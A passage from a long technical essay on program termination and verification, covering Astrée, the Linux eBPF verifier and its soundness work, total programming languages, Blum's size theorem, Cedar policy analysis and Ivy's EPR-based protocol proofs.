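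Such refinements cut the 1,200 alarms to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program. By November 2003 none were left. According to *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, from the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, Astrée then proved automatically that the A340's primary flight-control software, 132,000 lines of C, has no run-time errors. The analysis took an hour and twenty minutes on an ordinary 2.8 GHz PC, with 300 megabytes of memory. Flight-control code was growing quickly, and Cousot (2007) puts the A380's at a million lines. The IEEE Control Systems Society (IEEE CSS, 2019) reports that Astrée analysed the A380's fly-by-wire code in 14 hours with no false positives.

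Souyris and Delmas, of Airbus, found that Astrée already gave few false alarms on the class of programs it was built for, but argued that safety and industrial reasons required removing even those with a newly tuned analysis. *AstréeA* takes the Airbus results as disproof of the common belief that sound analysers are too imprecise to be useful for verification, and the results do disprove it for this family of programs. The AstréeA tool extends Astrée to programs with several tasks running at once. Its test case was 1.6 million lines of Airbus software, and after four years the tool could analyse all of it, "albeit with many alarms", according to *INS*, a project page of the French research agency ANR.

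### The Linux eBPF verifier

eBPF lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic, monitor performance or enforce security rules. Each of Meta's servers runs more than 50 of them. Since a bad memory access in the kernel can crash or compromise the whole machine, the kernel's eBPF verifier analyses every program before it runs, and the kernel rejects any that fail. Anyone might write these programs, so Linux developers cannot adjust both the code and the analyser until the alarms are gone, as Airbus and the Astrée team could.

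An eBPF program works on eleven 64-bit registers. As Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026) explain in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, the verifier keeps five descriptions of the number in each register. Four are ranges, one each for signed 64-bit, unsigned 64-bit, signed 32-bit and unsigned 32-bit numbers. The fifth marks every bit as 0, 1 or unknown, so the pattern 01x0 stands for 4 and 6. The verifier uses the descriptions to narrow each other, so a range of 2 to 6 combined with 01x0 becomes 4 to 6. It also updates them after instructions and tests. Adding 10 changes a range of 2 to 6 into 12 to 16, and after a successful test for "greater than 10", a range of 5 to 15 becomes 11 to 15.

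The range analysis of SUM merged all the values that could reach the top of the loop. The eBPF verifier instead follows each path separately. When it cannot determine the outcome of a test, it explores one branch and then the other. This is more precise, but ten such tests in a row can give 1,024 paths, and twenty about a million. To limit the work, the verifier records states it has already found safe and abandons a path that reaches the same instruction in a state that one of these covers. *Making Sense of State Pruning* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025) dates this pruning to 29 September 2014, three days after the first version of the verifier.

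Pruning sometimes isn't enough, so the verifier rejects a program if it hasn't finished checking it after examining a million instructions, counting repeats. *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) adds that users without special privileges also face an older limit of 4,096 instructions on the length of a program. Most programs never come near the million-instruction limit, but the developers of Cilium, a networking tool for large clusters of machines, regularly adjust their code to stay within it.

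For years the verifier dealt with non-termination by banning all loops. Corbet (2018), in *Bounded loops in BPF programs*, calls this heavy-handed because it also excluded many useful programs. Programmers got around the ban by having the compiler repeat a loop's body once for each pass. In June 2019, Starovoitov (2019), in *[PATCH v3 bpf-next 4/9] bpf*, proposed letting the verifier simulate all the passes itself, and kernel 5.3 allowed bounded loops on that basis.

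This method does not use ranking functions. If the abstract run ends on every path within the budget, every real run ends too. The verifier would accept a small loop like SUM2, because i and j have single known values on each pass, so it needs no fact about their sum. But a loop of a million passes exhausts the budget, however simple it is. A reader of the LWN article *Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel*, massimiliano (2019), worried that the verifier is itself subject to the halting problem, because it is written in C, a language in which programs can run forever. Another reader answered that it always halts, "simply because it gives up after a while".

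Widening would remove the need to simulate every pass, and Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, is trying to add it. His analysis first works out how each register changes per pass. For a counter i that runs from 0 to 1,000, it then widens i's range to cover all the passes, and the verifier finishes in two visits rather than a thousand. But if the loop also changes a register p for which the analysis finds no formula, widening i adds work. With i anywhere from 0 to 999, the loop might seem to exit on any pass, so the verifier has to explore a thousand exits, each with its own value of p.

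Zingerman's current workaround counts down the remaining passes to rule out the false exits. He tested it on 6,705 programs. Among the 382 that needed more than 10,000 instructions of analysis, 89 needed less than half as much work as before and another 54 needed 10 to 50 percent less. However, it also rejected 38 programs that the old verifier had accepted, five of them because they ran out of budget.

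### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives a small example of a false rejection. A program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first call writes at most 800 bytes and returns the number written, *usize*. The second call starts at position *usize* and writes at most 800 − *usize* bytes, so it can never write past the end. The verifier tracks the second call's starting position and length separately, each with a range of 0 to 800. It adds the two ranges, gets 0 to 1,600, and rejects the program. As in SUM2, safety depends on the sum of two quantities, but the verifier keeps only their individual ranges.

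Other rejections come from code that can never run. The verifier can fail to detect that its separate descriptions of a register contradict each other. For example, the range may be 5 to 11 while the bit pattern allows only 4 and 12. No number satisfies both, so no real run reaches this point. The verifier misses the contradiction if it compares only the end points, because 4 to 12 overlaps with 5 to 11. It then continues analysing an impossible path and may find a bad memory access there. According to Vishwanathan and colleagues, contradictions like this have caused trouble for over three years. In one incident the verifier rejected Cilium's valid networking programs after a reboot, and an entire cluster lost its connections.

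Their remedy jumps from a given number to the next one that the bit pattern allows. From 5 the next is 12, which is above 11, so the path is impossible and the verifier can drop it. The old verifier rejected five test programs whose only faults lay on impossible paths, and the modified one accepted all five. In another experiment, the old verifier followed an impossible branch through 18 further conditional tests, which created 262,144 paths, and it reached its limit before finishing. The new one finished after 10 instructions. On 5,563 existing test cases, Vishwanathan and colleagues found that verification took 1.48 percent longer and no verdicts changed. Those cases already had the expected results, so they show that the change is harmless but not how many wrongly rejected programs it would accept. The kernel has adopted the jumping operation.

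Programmers often cannot tell why the eBPF verifier rejected their code. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections and observed that the error message gives the place where verification stopped, but the fact needed for the proof may have been lost much earlier in the program. Since the verifier reads compiled code, a compiler can also cause a rejection by rearranging instructions without changing what the program does.

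*Prove It to the Kernel*, which won a best-paper award at the 2025 SOSP conference, presents a way to get safe programs accepted without making the kernel's own analysis much more complex. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, explained the system, BCF, when he offered it to the kernel's developers. When a check fails on a path through the program, the kernel writes a formula stating that the program takes that path and the check fails. An ordinary program outside the kernel runs a solver, which tries to prove that the formula can never be true. The kernel then verifies the proof step by step, a limited form of proof-carrying code.

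In Sun's example, a program shifts a 32-bit number so that every bit becomes a copy of its sign bit, which leaves either 0 or −1. It then combines the result with a mask, which leaves either 0 or −134. The program takes one path only if this value is −136, so that path is impossible. The verifier records each bit as unknown but doesn't record that the bits are all copies of the same one, so it treats the path as possible and reports an uninitialised register on it. The solver proves the path impossible in 715 steps, and the proof takes up about 17 kilobytes.

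With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and checking the largest took about three seconds or less. Sun puts the checker at about 5,000 lines of code, compared with more than 500,000 for a solver. The results show that the verifier's approximations caused most of the rejections in the benchmark, and that a stronger prover could find the missing facts. They do not show how often the verifier rejects safe code in general, because the benchmark contains only rejected programs.

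### Checking the verifier itself

Incompleteness makes some extra work for users, but unsoundness defeats the purpose of a verifier. Bugs in the eBPF verifier have let unsafe programs into the kernel several times, so researchers have begun proving parts of the verifier correct.

They began with its arithmetic. *Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers* (2021) studied the patterns of known and unknown bits and supplied a provably sound way to multiply them that was faster than the kernel's. The kernel then adopted it. Agni, a tool that Vishwanathan and other Rutgers researchers published in 2023, also covers the ranges. It translates the kernel's C code into logical formulas and uses a solver to look for an actual value that could fall outside the range the code computes. If it finds one, Agni tries to produce a small eBPF program that demonstrates the error.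 The team checked 16 kernel versions from 4.14 to 5.19, found new bugs in older ones, and proved the range analysis sound in the latest. Later checks extend to version 7.1-rc1.

The kernel's developers did not write the code with proofs in mind, which made the work harder. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024), looking back on four years of this work, report that some of the verifier's operations are unsound on their own and that a later shared step corrects their results. A proof about such an operation fails unless it includes that step.

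Agni's theorem also has a gap, which explains how the contradictory descriptions survived so long. It guarantees that the verifier never rules out a value that a real run could produce. No real run takes an impossible path, so the guarantee holds there whatever the verifier does. Errors on those paths can make the verifier reject a safe program but not accept an unsafe one.

These proofs all concern how the verifier tracks numbers, but it also has to handle pointers, pruning and calls into the kernel. *Formalizing the Linux eBPF Core ISA* provides a machine-checked account of what 160 eBPF instructions do, along with another soundness proof for the bit patterns. But in 2024, *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* described a proof of the whole verifier as an open research problem and a "huge undertaking", made harder by how quickly the code changes. LWN, a news site for Linux developers,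 reports at least 73 bug fixes to the verifier's main source file between kernels 6.3 and 6.13, counting only changes that touched no other file. Sun and Su's *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* concludes that testing and verification have not stopped new soundness bugs, and proposes safeguards that would still work when the verifier is wrong.

A small proof checker should be easier to get right, but Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker while trying to formalise it, including unsound rules and steps that it accepted without checking. Some could have let an unsafe program through. They wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved in Lean, a proof assistant, that it accepts a proof only if the formula is impossible. On 1,891 test proofs, Keel accepted everything that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 valid proofs that BCF's checker had rejected, and ran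 1.3 times as fast overall. The result still depends on the verifier writing down the right formula, which Keel does not check.

*Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) argues that the eBPF verifier has become a liability, partly because of its bugs and partly because of helper functions, which are ready-made kernel routines that eBPF programs may call. When the verifier's limits make something impossible to write in eBPF, developers add a helper that does it, and the verifier does not analyse the helper's code. The more correct programs an analyser rejects, the more reason developers have to add such helpers, so incompleteness can weaken safety.

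*Rex*, a 2025 design for kernel extensions, relies mostly on the programming language for safety. Developers write extensions in the safe part of Rust, whose compiler rules out many memory errors. Rex uses a small run-time system to enforce termination rather than trying to prove in advance that an extension will stop.

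## Languages in which every program halts

Rex stops an extension that runs too long, and analysers check a program after it is written. A language designer can instead leave out the features that let a program run forever. In a total language, every program halts on every input. No tool has to search for a ranking function, because the rules of the language ensure that one exists.

### Loops with a fixed number of passes

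In 1967 Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs*, described a language with only five kinds of instruction. LOOP programs work on registers that hold nonnegative whole numbers of any size. X = 0 clears a register, X = X + 1 adds one to it, and X = Y copies one register into another. LOOP X and END enclose a block, which the computer repeats as many times as the number in X when the loop begins. This program doubles X:

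```
LOOP X
    X = X + 1
END
```

If X starts at 5, the loop makes five passes and leaves X at 10. Changes to X inside the loop do not affect the number of passes. If the computer instead compared its count with the current value of X, the loop would never end.

Every LOOP program halts. A program without loops runs each instruction once and then stops. A loop repeats its block a fixed number of times, so it halts if the block always halts. The same reasoning applies to loops inside loops.

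LOOP programs can multiply, raise numbers to powers and find the hundredth prime. Meyer and Ritchie proved that LOOP programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. Primitive recursion defines a function by giving its value at 0 and a rule for computing its value at y + 1 from its value at y. For example, the factorial function is defined by 0! = 1 and (y + 1)! = (y + 1) × y!.

Euclid's algorithm is awkward to write in this language. Its second number, b, gets smaller on every pass, so a LOOP program can repeat the body b times and do nothing once the remainder reaches 0. For b near 2⁶⁴, that means about 18 billion billion passes, while the ordinary program needs at most 128. A programmer can set the loop to 128 passes instead, but first has to prove that 128 are enough.

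A limit on a LOOP program's running time can also be computed from the program's length and how deeply its loops are nested. For loops nested two deep, Meyer and Ritchie build the limit from 2ˣ. For three deep, they build it from a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below, which has 19,729 digits when x = 5. They write that a program that needed the limit for seven levels might as well contain an infinite loop, because on inputs above two it would outlast the galaxy. The Ackermann function eventually grows faster than any of these limits, so no LOOP program can compute it, even though the size-change test shows that its computation always halts.

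### Recursion on smaller data

Functional programs repeat work by having functions call themselves. In 2004 Turner, in *Total Functional Programming*, proposed a discipline for writing such programs that excludes non-termination. He had already set out its rules in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (1995). The main one is that a function may call itself only on a part of the argument it received, which is known as structural recursion. A list is either empty or a first item followed by a shorter list, so this function obeys the rule:

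```
function LENGTH(list):
    if list is empty: return 0
    return 1 + LENGTH(list without its first item)
```

If a function may call itself only on a smaller part of its data, it must eventually stop calling itself, because the data is finite. A compiler can check this rule from the program's text, so the programmer doesn't have to write a proof.

Turner's other two rules close loopholes. The first requires every built-in operation to return a value, so he sets 0/0 to 0. The second forbids a data type from containing functions that take that same type as input. Without the second rule, one could pack a function g into a value Wrap(g) and define f(Wrap(g)) = g(Wrap(g)). The definition of f contains no call to f, but f(Wrap(f)) turns into f(Wrap(f)), so it runs forever.

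This language is much more powerful than LOOP because its functions can take other functions as inputs. It can compute the Ackermann function, for instance. Some algorithms have to be rewritten to obey the rule. Quicksort breaks it by splitting a list into two new lists that are not parts of the original. Treesort obeys it by first arranging the items in a tree and then working through the branches. Turner pointed out that each version of Quicksort has a Treesort that makes exactly the same comparisons. He estimated that around 80 percent of the algorithms people ordinarily write already obey the rule, but gave no count to support the figure. He conceded that Euclid's algorithm is hard to express naturally.

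Fast exponentiation breaks the rule too. It computes xⁿ for even n by squaring x and halving n, and half of n is not a part of n in Turner's sense. He gets around this by working through the binary digits of n. Walther recursion, a method based on work by the computer scientist Christoph Walther, accepts more programs without such rewriting, because its checker also analyses helper functions. Suppose the program defines half of 0 and half of 1 as 0, and half of n + 2 as one more than half of n. From this definition the checker can establish that half of n is at most n, and less than n when n is above 0. It can then accept an exponentiation function that calls itself on half of n.

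Proof assistants such as Rocq, Agda and Lean require termination for a further reason. In these systems a proof is a program, and the statement it proves is the program's type. *General Recursion*, a chapter of a Coq textbook, warns that one could prove any theorem with an infinite loop. Seo (2015), in *Total functional programming*, illustrates the danger with a function defined by loop(n) = 1 + loop(n). If loop(0) were a number, subtracting it from both sides would give 0 = 1.

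Rocq therefore accepts a recursive function only if its text passes a small set of conservative checks. Agda's checker uses the size-change principle, so it accepts the Ackermann function directly. It rejects the following function, an example from McBride, in *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*:

```
function F(n):
    if n = 0: return 0
    return 1 + F(F(n − 1))
```

F always returns its input. But the outer call is on F(n − 1), and showing that this is less than n requires first working out what F returns.

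When Lean's structural check fails, the programmer can name a quantity and prove that every recursive call lowers it. For Euclid's algorithm, this quantity is again b. The code stays short, with the termination proof beside it.

*Strong Functional Pearl* (Stump, Jenkins and colleagues, 2020) notes that checks on a program's text are also brittle, since moving part of a recursive function into a separate function can easily make a checker reject it, even though the program still does the same thing. One remedy is to record a bound on the data's size in its type, so that the bound is still available after the move. Among newer languages, Flix has an annotation, @Terminates, for functions that the compiler should check for structural recursion, while Bosatsu requires every loop to have a shrinking argument or an explicit counter.

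### Servers that run forever

An operating system is not supposed to stop. *Data and Codata* (sigfpe, 2007) explains that nobody can write one in a language whose loops all have a limit fixed in advance, but that unlimited loops also allow programs that run forever without producing any output.

Turner's solution is to treat an operating system as a function from a stream of requests to a stream of responses. Such a stream is codata, a structure that may be infinite and that the computer works out only as far as something asks for it. A function that produces codata may call itself without limit, provided that it supplies the next item first:

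```
function SERVE(state, requests):
    output ANSWER(state, first request)
    continue with SERVE(UPDATE(state, first request), remaining requests)
```

ANSWER and UPDATE work on finite data and obey the ordinary rules, so they always halt. SERVE therefore answers each request after finitely many steps, however many requests arrive, a property called productivity. A server that silently skipped malformed requests would break the rule, because it might go on skipping forever. The server can output "rejected" for each one instead. A productive server can still be slow, because finitely many steps can take a very long time.

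The rule also excludes the twin-prime search, because it may run out of pairs to output. A productive version could output "no pair" for each number that fails. Turner had a similar problem with the sieve of Eratosthenes, the classic method of listing primes, and had to build in a limit on the gap between consecutive primes. Productivity can be hard to prove, even for experts. *Turner, Bird, Eratosthenes* discusses a short prime-listing program that Richard Bird set as a textbook exercise, and reports that Bird's hint for the proof is incorrect.

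### No ordinary interpreter for itself

An interpreter takes the text of a program and an input, and returns what the program would return. Programmers have written interpreters for many languages in the same language, but this is impossible in a total one. Suppose that L is a total language with numbered programs, and that an L program I(p, x) returns the output of program number p on input x. If L can add one, D(x) = I(x, x) + 1 is also an L program, with some number d. Then

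D(d) = I(d, d) + 1 = D(d) + 1,

which no number satisfies. In an ordinary language D(d) simply runs forever, so there is no contradiction.

An interpreter for L would always halt, because every L program does, so it is an always-halting program that L cannot express. A stronger total language can express it, and a still stronger one can express that language's interpreter. Turner thought programmers could easily accept this limit, partly because the argument doesn't rule out a compiler for L written in L, which would translate programs without running them.

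So it was a surprise when Brown and Palsberg (2016), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, presented a self-interpreter for Fω, a small typed language in which every program halts. They represent a program of type T by data of type Exp T, and their interpreter recovers the program from this data. The diagonal program D would have to use the same x both as the representation of a function and as that function's input. If x represents a function from type A to type B, x has type Exp(A → B). The function accepts only inputs of type A, so A would have to be Exp(A → B), a type that contains itself. Brown and Palsberg explain that type checking excludes D, so the contradiction never arises.

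How much Brown and Palsberg's result achieves depends on how one defines an interpreter. Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, showed that practically any total language with numbers and pairs meets their conditions. His construction represents a program as a pair containing a code number and the program itself, and the "interpreter" just returns the second item. Bauer admits that this abuses the definition, and says that Brown and Palsberg's version has good structural properties that his lacks.

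*The Normalization Barrier Revisited* (Ding and Zhang, 2024) considers an interpreter closer to the ones programmers use. This interpreter takes any program text, coded as a number, checks the types itself, and returns either the coded result or an error. All texts then have the same type, so x can again be both program and input. With a helper that joins two pieces of code, this leads to the same contradiction as before, so Fω cannot contain such an interpreter. Ding and Zhang stress that their result is compatible with Brown and Palsberg's, because the two concern different kinds of interpreter. Research continues on the cases in between, and Verkleij's *A study in meta* claims that one always-halting language can have a self-evaluator, a program that runs a represented program and returns a representation of the result.

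### Always-halting functions that a theory misses

A designer could be more generous and allow any program that comes with a proof that it always halts. Even this rule excludes some always-halting functions. Take a sound theory whose proofs a computer can list, and consider this program:

```
program MISSED(n):
    list the theory's proofs until the n-th one that
        has the form "program P halts on every input"
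    return P(n) + 1
```

The search ends because there are infinitely many such proofs, and P(n) has a value because the theory is sound, so MISSED halts on every input. But its output on input n differs from that of the n-th program in the list, so no program in the list computes the same function. The theory therefore cannot prove that MISSED, or any other program for that function, always halts.

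For each input, a record of the run proves that MISSED halts, but the theory has no single proof that covers all inputs. The argument above is such a proof, but it assumes that the theory is sound, which the theory cannot prove. Adding that assumption as an axiom gives a stronger theory, which has its own missed function.

For some languages, logicians know exactly which functions can be computed. System F, a simpler relative of Fω, computes exactly those functions on whole numbers that can be proved total in second-order arithmetic, a theorem given in *Expressiveness of System F* (Saurin, 2024). Kurt Gödel's System T, on which Turner based his discipline, computes exactly those that can be proved total in first-order arithmetic.

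Some of the computable functions that cannot be written in System T are defined without reference to programs or proofs. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents also written this way. Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term, changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the one after, and so on. The sequence from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 121 million digits. Every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches 0, but this cannot be proved in first-order arithmetic, so no System T program computes the number of steps for every starting value.

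This loss matters less in practice than it might seem. Turner describes a "sledge-hammer" method for rewriting any algorithm whose running time we can bound. The rewritten program computes the bound, then counts down from it while the algorithm runs. If L can express the bound, it can express the algorithm. Any function that L cannot express must therefore take longer, on some inputs, than any bound L can express. The bounds that LOOP programs can express include towers of exponents, so LOOP programs can compute any function that runs in a reasonable time on every input. The practical drawbacks of a total language are slower, longer programs and more work for the programmer.

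### Blum's size theorem

Manuel Blum proved a theorem in 1967 about the length of programs. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) explains that for any total language L and any rate of growth, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, L can express some function whose shortest program in L is longer than its shortest program in an ordinary language by at least that much.

One way to prove it is to fix a whole number k and write the following program in an ordinary language, including an interpreter for L:

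```
program BIG(i):
    N = 2^(2^k)
    if L has an i-th program of at most N characters:
        return that program's output on i, plus 1
    else: return 0
```

BIG always halts, because every L program does. No L program of N characters or fewer computes the same function, since the i-th such program's output differs from BIG's on input i. There are only finitely many programs that short, so BIG returns 0 for all sufficiently large inputs. An L program longer than N characters can therefore compute the function by storing the earlier values in a table and returning 0 for every other input.

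The length of BIG hardly depends on k, since only the digits of k change. Suppose that BIG takes fewer than 10,000 characters when k = 10,000, which is ample room for an interpreter of a language like LOOP. The shortest L program for the same function then has more than 2^(2^10,000) characters.

*Old Neglected Theorems* attributes the difference in program length to where the termination proof is kept. A total language builds the proof into the program, but the argument that BIG halts is not in BIG's text. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) likewise observes that there is no limit to how much shorter a program can be if only an outside proof guarantees that it halts.

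BIG is artificial, and the theorem does not show that useful programs grow like this. *Old Neglected Theorems* gives the greatest common divisor as a natural problem that is awkward to program in System T, where every recursive call must go down by exactly one. In Turner's Treesort and exponentiation programs, by contrast, a better choice of data removed the difficulty without slowing the programs. Keeping the termination proof in a separate text, as Lean allows, keeps the running code short. The theorem still applies to the program and proof together, because programs accompanied by proofs also form a total language, and for some functions the combined text must be enormous.

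### Undecidable questions about halting programs

If every program halts, we can find out what a program does on a given input by running it. Questions about all inputs are another matter. Rice observed that his result also covers the primitive recursive functions, and for the question "does this program always return 0?" the proof is short. Take any Turing machine M with its input, and write:

```
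program WITHIN(t):
    simulate M for t steps
    if M has stopped: return 1
    else: return 0
```

Each step of M is a simple calculation that WITHIN repeats t times, so WITHIN can be a LOOP program, and it halts for every t. It returns 0 for every t if and only if M never halts. A computer can generate WITHIN from a description of M. An algorithm that determined whether any given LOOP program always returns 0 would therefore solve the halting problem, so none exists. No algorithm can decide whether two LOOP programs compute the same function either, because one of them could be the program that always returns 0.

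If M is the six-state machine Antihydra and we replace "return 1" with "send the secret key", the new program always halts and is only a few lines long, but nobody has proved that it never sends the key.

Even when every program halts, questions about running time can be undecidable. Meyer and Ritchie proved that for programs with loops nested up to three deep, no algorithm can always tell whether the program runs within the limits for two levels, and the same is true at every greater depth. The limit on running time read from a program's text is correct but sometimes far too high, and no algorithm can fix every such overestimate.

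Proofs about individual programs are simpler in a language where every program halts. Turner notes that in such a "total" language, e − e = 0 for every expression e that stands for a number, whereas in an ordinary language e might run forever and have no value to subtract. But someone still has to find the proofs. This would also be true of the always-halting AI models that some researchers propose. Answering questions about every program automatically requires a much more restricted language than LOOP.

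### What a step counter leaves unproved

A programmer can make a program halt by limiting its steps, as with the limit on passes that repaired the Collatz loop. McBride calls this the "petrol-driven" approach. The program starts with a supply of fuel, uses one unit for each recursive call, and returns either an answer or a report that the fuel has run out. Adding fuel never changes an answer the program has already reached. A checker accepts the program because the fuel decreases with every call.

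The fuel counter satisfies the checker, but anyone who wants to be certain of an answer still has to prove that the original loop ends before the fuel runs out. For Euclid's algorithm on 64-bit numbers, the earlier halving argument proves that fuel for 128 passes is always enough. Nobody can do this for the Collatz loop, so when the limited version runs out of fuel, we can't tell whether the original loop would eventually end or run forever.

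A user can always add more fuel and continue. McBride therefore thinks it means little to say that total languages are not Turing-complete, meaning that they cannot express everything a Turing machine can compute. A total language can describe any Turing machine, and the system around it can keep running the machine for as long as the user is willing to wait.

Codata can do the refilling automatically. In Venanzio Capretta's method, a program outputs "later" after each stage of work until it has an answer. The stream is productive even if the answer never comes, because "later" counts as an item. If a server's responses may include "later", productivity does not guarantee that any request gets an answer. The specification has to require a real answer after finitely many steps, and the programmer has to prove that the server gives one.

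## Languages and data formats narrow enough for automatic decisions

All LOOP programs halt, but no algorithm can decide for every LOOP program whether it returns 0 on all inputs, because LOOP can simulate a Turing machine for any given number of steps. Some languages are too weak to run this simulation, and for a few of them an algorithm can answer questions about how any program behaves on all inputs.

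### What Cedar leaves out

Cedar is a language for access rules, developed at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. When someone tries to open a document in an application, the application sends Cedar a request that names the user, the action and the document. Cedar evaluates the request against the application's rules, called policies. Each policy permits or forbids the requests that meet its conditions. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy applies to it and no forbid policy does.

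*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy language without side effects, general loops or user-defined functions. A condition can compare two values, test whether a user belongs to a team, or look for an item in a set. It can add and subtract whole numbers but multiply them only by a constant. According to AWS, the language also omits floating-point numbers and regular expressions, so a policy can match text only against simple wildcard patterns.

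Cedar also has no operators for reformatting text, partly because, according to Cedar's *Security requirement*, they would disrupt automated reasoning about policies. The application therefore has to put its data into a standard form before it calls Cedar. If it doesn't convert email addresses to lower case, no analysis of the policies will reveal the mistake.

In such a small language, deciding whether to allow a single request always finishes, usually in time proportional to the size of the policies. Developers also have questions about all possible requests, such as whether a tidier set of policies allows exactly what the old set did. Testing cannot settle this, because user names and file names can be any text.

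### Comparing two sets of policies

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example from a photo-sharing application. In slightly simplified form, a developer replaces one policy with three shorter ones:

```
OLD:
    permit viewing when the viewer is the owner,
        or the file is an image and is not private

NEW:
    permit viewing when the viewer is the owner
    permit viewing when the file is an image
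    forbid viewing when the file is private
```

Cedar's symbolic compiler translates both sets into logical formulas. The viewer and the file become unknowns, and each attribute of a file becomes an unknown function:

OLD = (viewer = owner(file)) or (image(file) and not private(file))

NEW = ((viewer = owner(file)) or image(file)) and not private(file)

The compiler passes the formula "OLD and not NEW" to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If the file is not private, OLD and NEW both reduce to "the viewer is the owner or the file is an image", so they agree. If the file is private, NEW is false and OLD reduces to "the viewer is the owner". The formula is therefore true only when a private file's owner views it. The solver returns an example, such as Alice viewing her own private photo, which the old policy permits and the new set forbids.

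No values satisfy "NEW and not OLD", so the new set is strictly less permissive. The developer can repair it by deleting the forbid policy and adding "and is not private" to the second permit policy. OLD and NEW are then the same formula, so the solver finds no difference in either direction.

This analysis is sound if, whenever it answers "no difference," that holds for every possible request. It is complete if every difference it reports is real. Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar so that the formulas stay within a decidable part of logic. Cedar's analysis can therefore be sound, complete and certain to terminate, which no verifier that handles all programs can be.

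Group membership nearly prevented this. Suppose a policy requires that team A belong to team B and team B to team A. Cedar does not allow circular membership, so no request can satisfy the policy. But the solver treats membership as another unknown function and may choose one that puts each team inside the other, which gives a false alarm. Adding the statement "for every team, that team does not belong to itself", along with a similar rule for teams within teams, would rule out these cycles, but Cutler and colleagues found that such "for every" statements make the formulas undecidable and cause the solver to time out or return "unknown".

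They instead state the rules only for the teams and other objects that the policies can reach. A policy has no loop that could run through all teams, so its text contains a finite list of expressions that refer to teams. The solver's answer may still contain circular memberships among other objects. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) removes these by deleting all memberships of objects that the policies never consult. This cannot change the decision.

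### Proofs and measurements for Cedar

In 2024 the proof that the translation is sound and complete existed only on paper. Torlak's version is in Lean and covers the whole Cedar language. The 2,239 lines of code took 158 hours to write, and the 21,747 lines of proof took 505. An earlier attempt in another tool, Dafny, needed about 8,000 lines of proof to cover only part of Cedar and was hard to maintain. Using the Lean proofs, Torlak wrote five analyses and proved them correct in one working day. The theorems assume that the solver is correct. AWS runs a Rust port of the code, which its developers test against the Lean version every day.

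Cutler and colleagues compared old and rewritten policies for three example applications, which took between about 45 and 134 milliseconds whether or not the rewriting was correct. Torlak ran 1,527 queries on eight published examples and needed at most seven seconds for any one application. Three of the eight had redundant policies or policies that hid the effect of others. These examples contain between 2 and 15 policies each, so the times are weak evidence of how long the analysis would take for organisations with thousands.

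More expressive policy languages give up some of this. Rego, a widely used alternative, builds on Datalog, a database language with recursive rules. No algorithm can decide whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. The older language that controls access to AWS itself is simpler than Cedar, but Torlak describes its analyser, Zelkova, as sound but not complete. AWS still runs Zelkova a billion times a day, so a tool can be very useful without being complete.

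### Protocols for any number of machines

Engineers who design distributed protocols, the rules by which several computers coordinate, face a similar question about infinitely many cases. They want a protocol to be safe for any number of machines. Consider a server that lends out a single lock:

```
grant(a):    if the lock is free: a now holds it, and it is not free
release(a):  if a holds the lock: a stops holding it, and it is free
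```

The requirement is that two machines never hold the lock at once. The engineer gives Ivy, a verification tool, an invariant that implies the requirement, and Ivy checks that the invariant is true at the start and that no step can break it. Suppose the engineer proposes the requirement itself. Ivy's solver finds a counterexample in which the lock is free although machine b holds it, and the server grants it to machine a. This never happens in a real run, but the proposed invariant does not exclude it. The engineer adds "if the lock is free, no machine holds it", and the check succeeds.

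Checking networks of at most three machines is enough to cover networks of every size. Granting the lock to machine a could break the invariant by leaving two machines, m and n, with the lock, or by leaving the lock both free and held by n. Either counterexample involves at most three machines. If one existed in a network of a thousand, we could delete the other 997 machines and still have a counterexample, because a statement about all machines stays true when we remove some of them. A network of three machines has only 16 states, since each machine either holds the lock or doesn't, and the lock is either free or not.

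Ivy uses effectively propositional logic (EPR), in which this argument always works. In EPR's basic form, every "there exists" in a formula must come before every "for all", and the formula cannot contain functions. "Every machine has a next machine" breaks the ordering rule. It requires a machine after machine a, another after that one, and so on, so we can no longer delete machines freely, and there may be no limit on the size of a counterexample.

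Designers therefore have to rephrase parts of their protocols. For machines arranged in a ring, Ivy users replace the function "next machine" with a relation, "b lies between a and c", and a few rules that the relation obeys. They treat the numbers that label a protocol's rounds as objects with an order but no arithmetic.

Paxos, a family of protocols that let machines agree on a value even if some fail, relies on any two majorities having a machine in common. EPR cannot express counting, so the designer introduces "quorums" as a separate kind of object and assumes that any two quorums share a machine. This assumption puts "there exists" after "for all", but it is harmless if no other statement produces new quorums from machines. Finitely many quorums then produce finitely many machines, and no further objects are generated. The designer must separately confirm that majorities satisfy the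 assumption.

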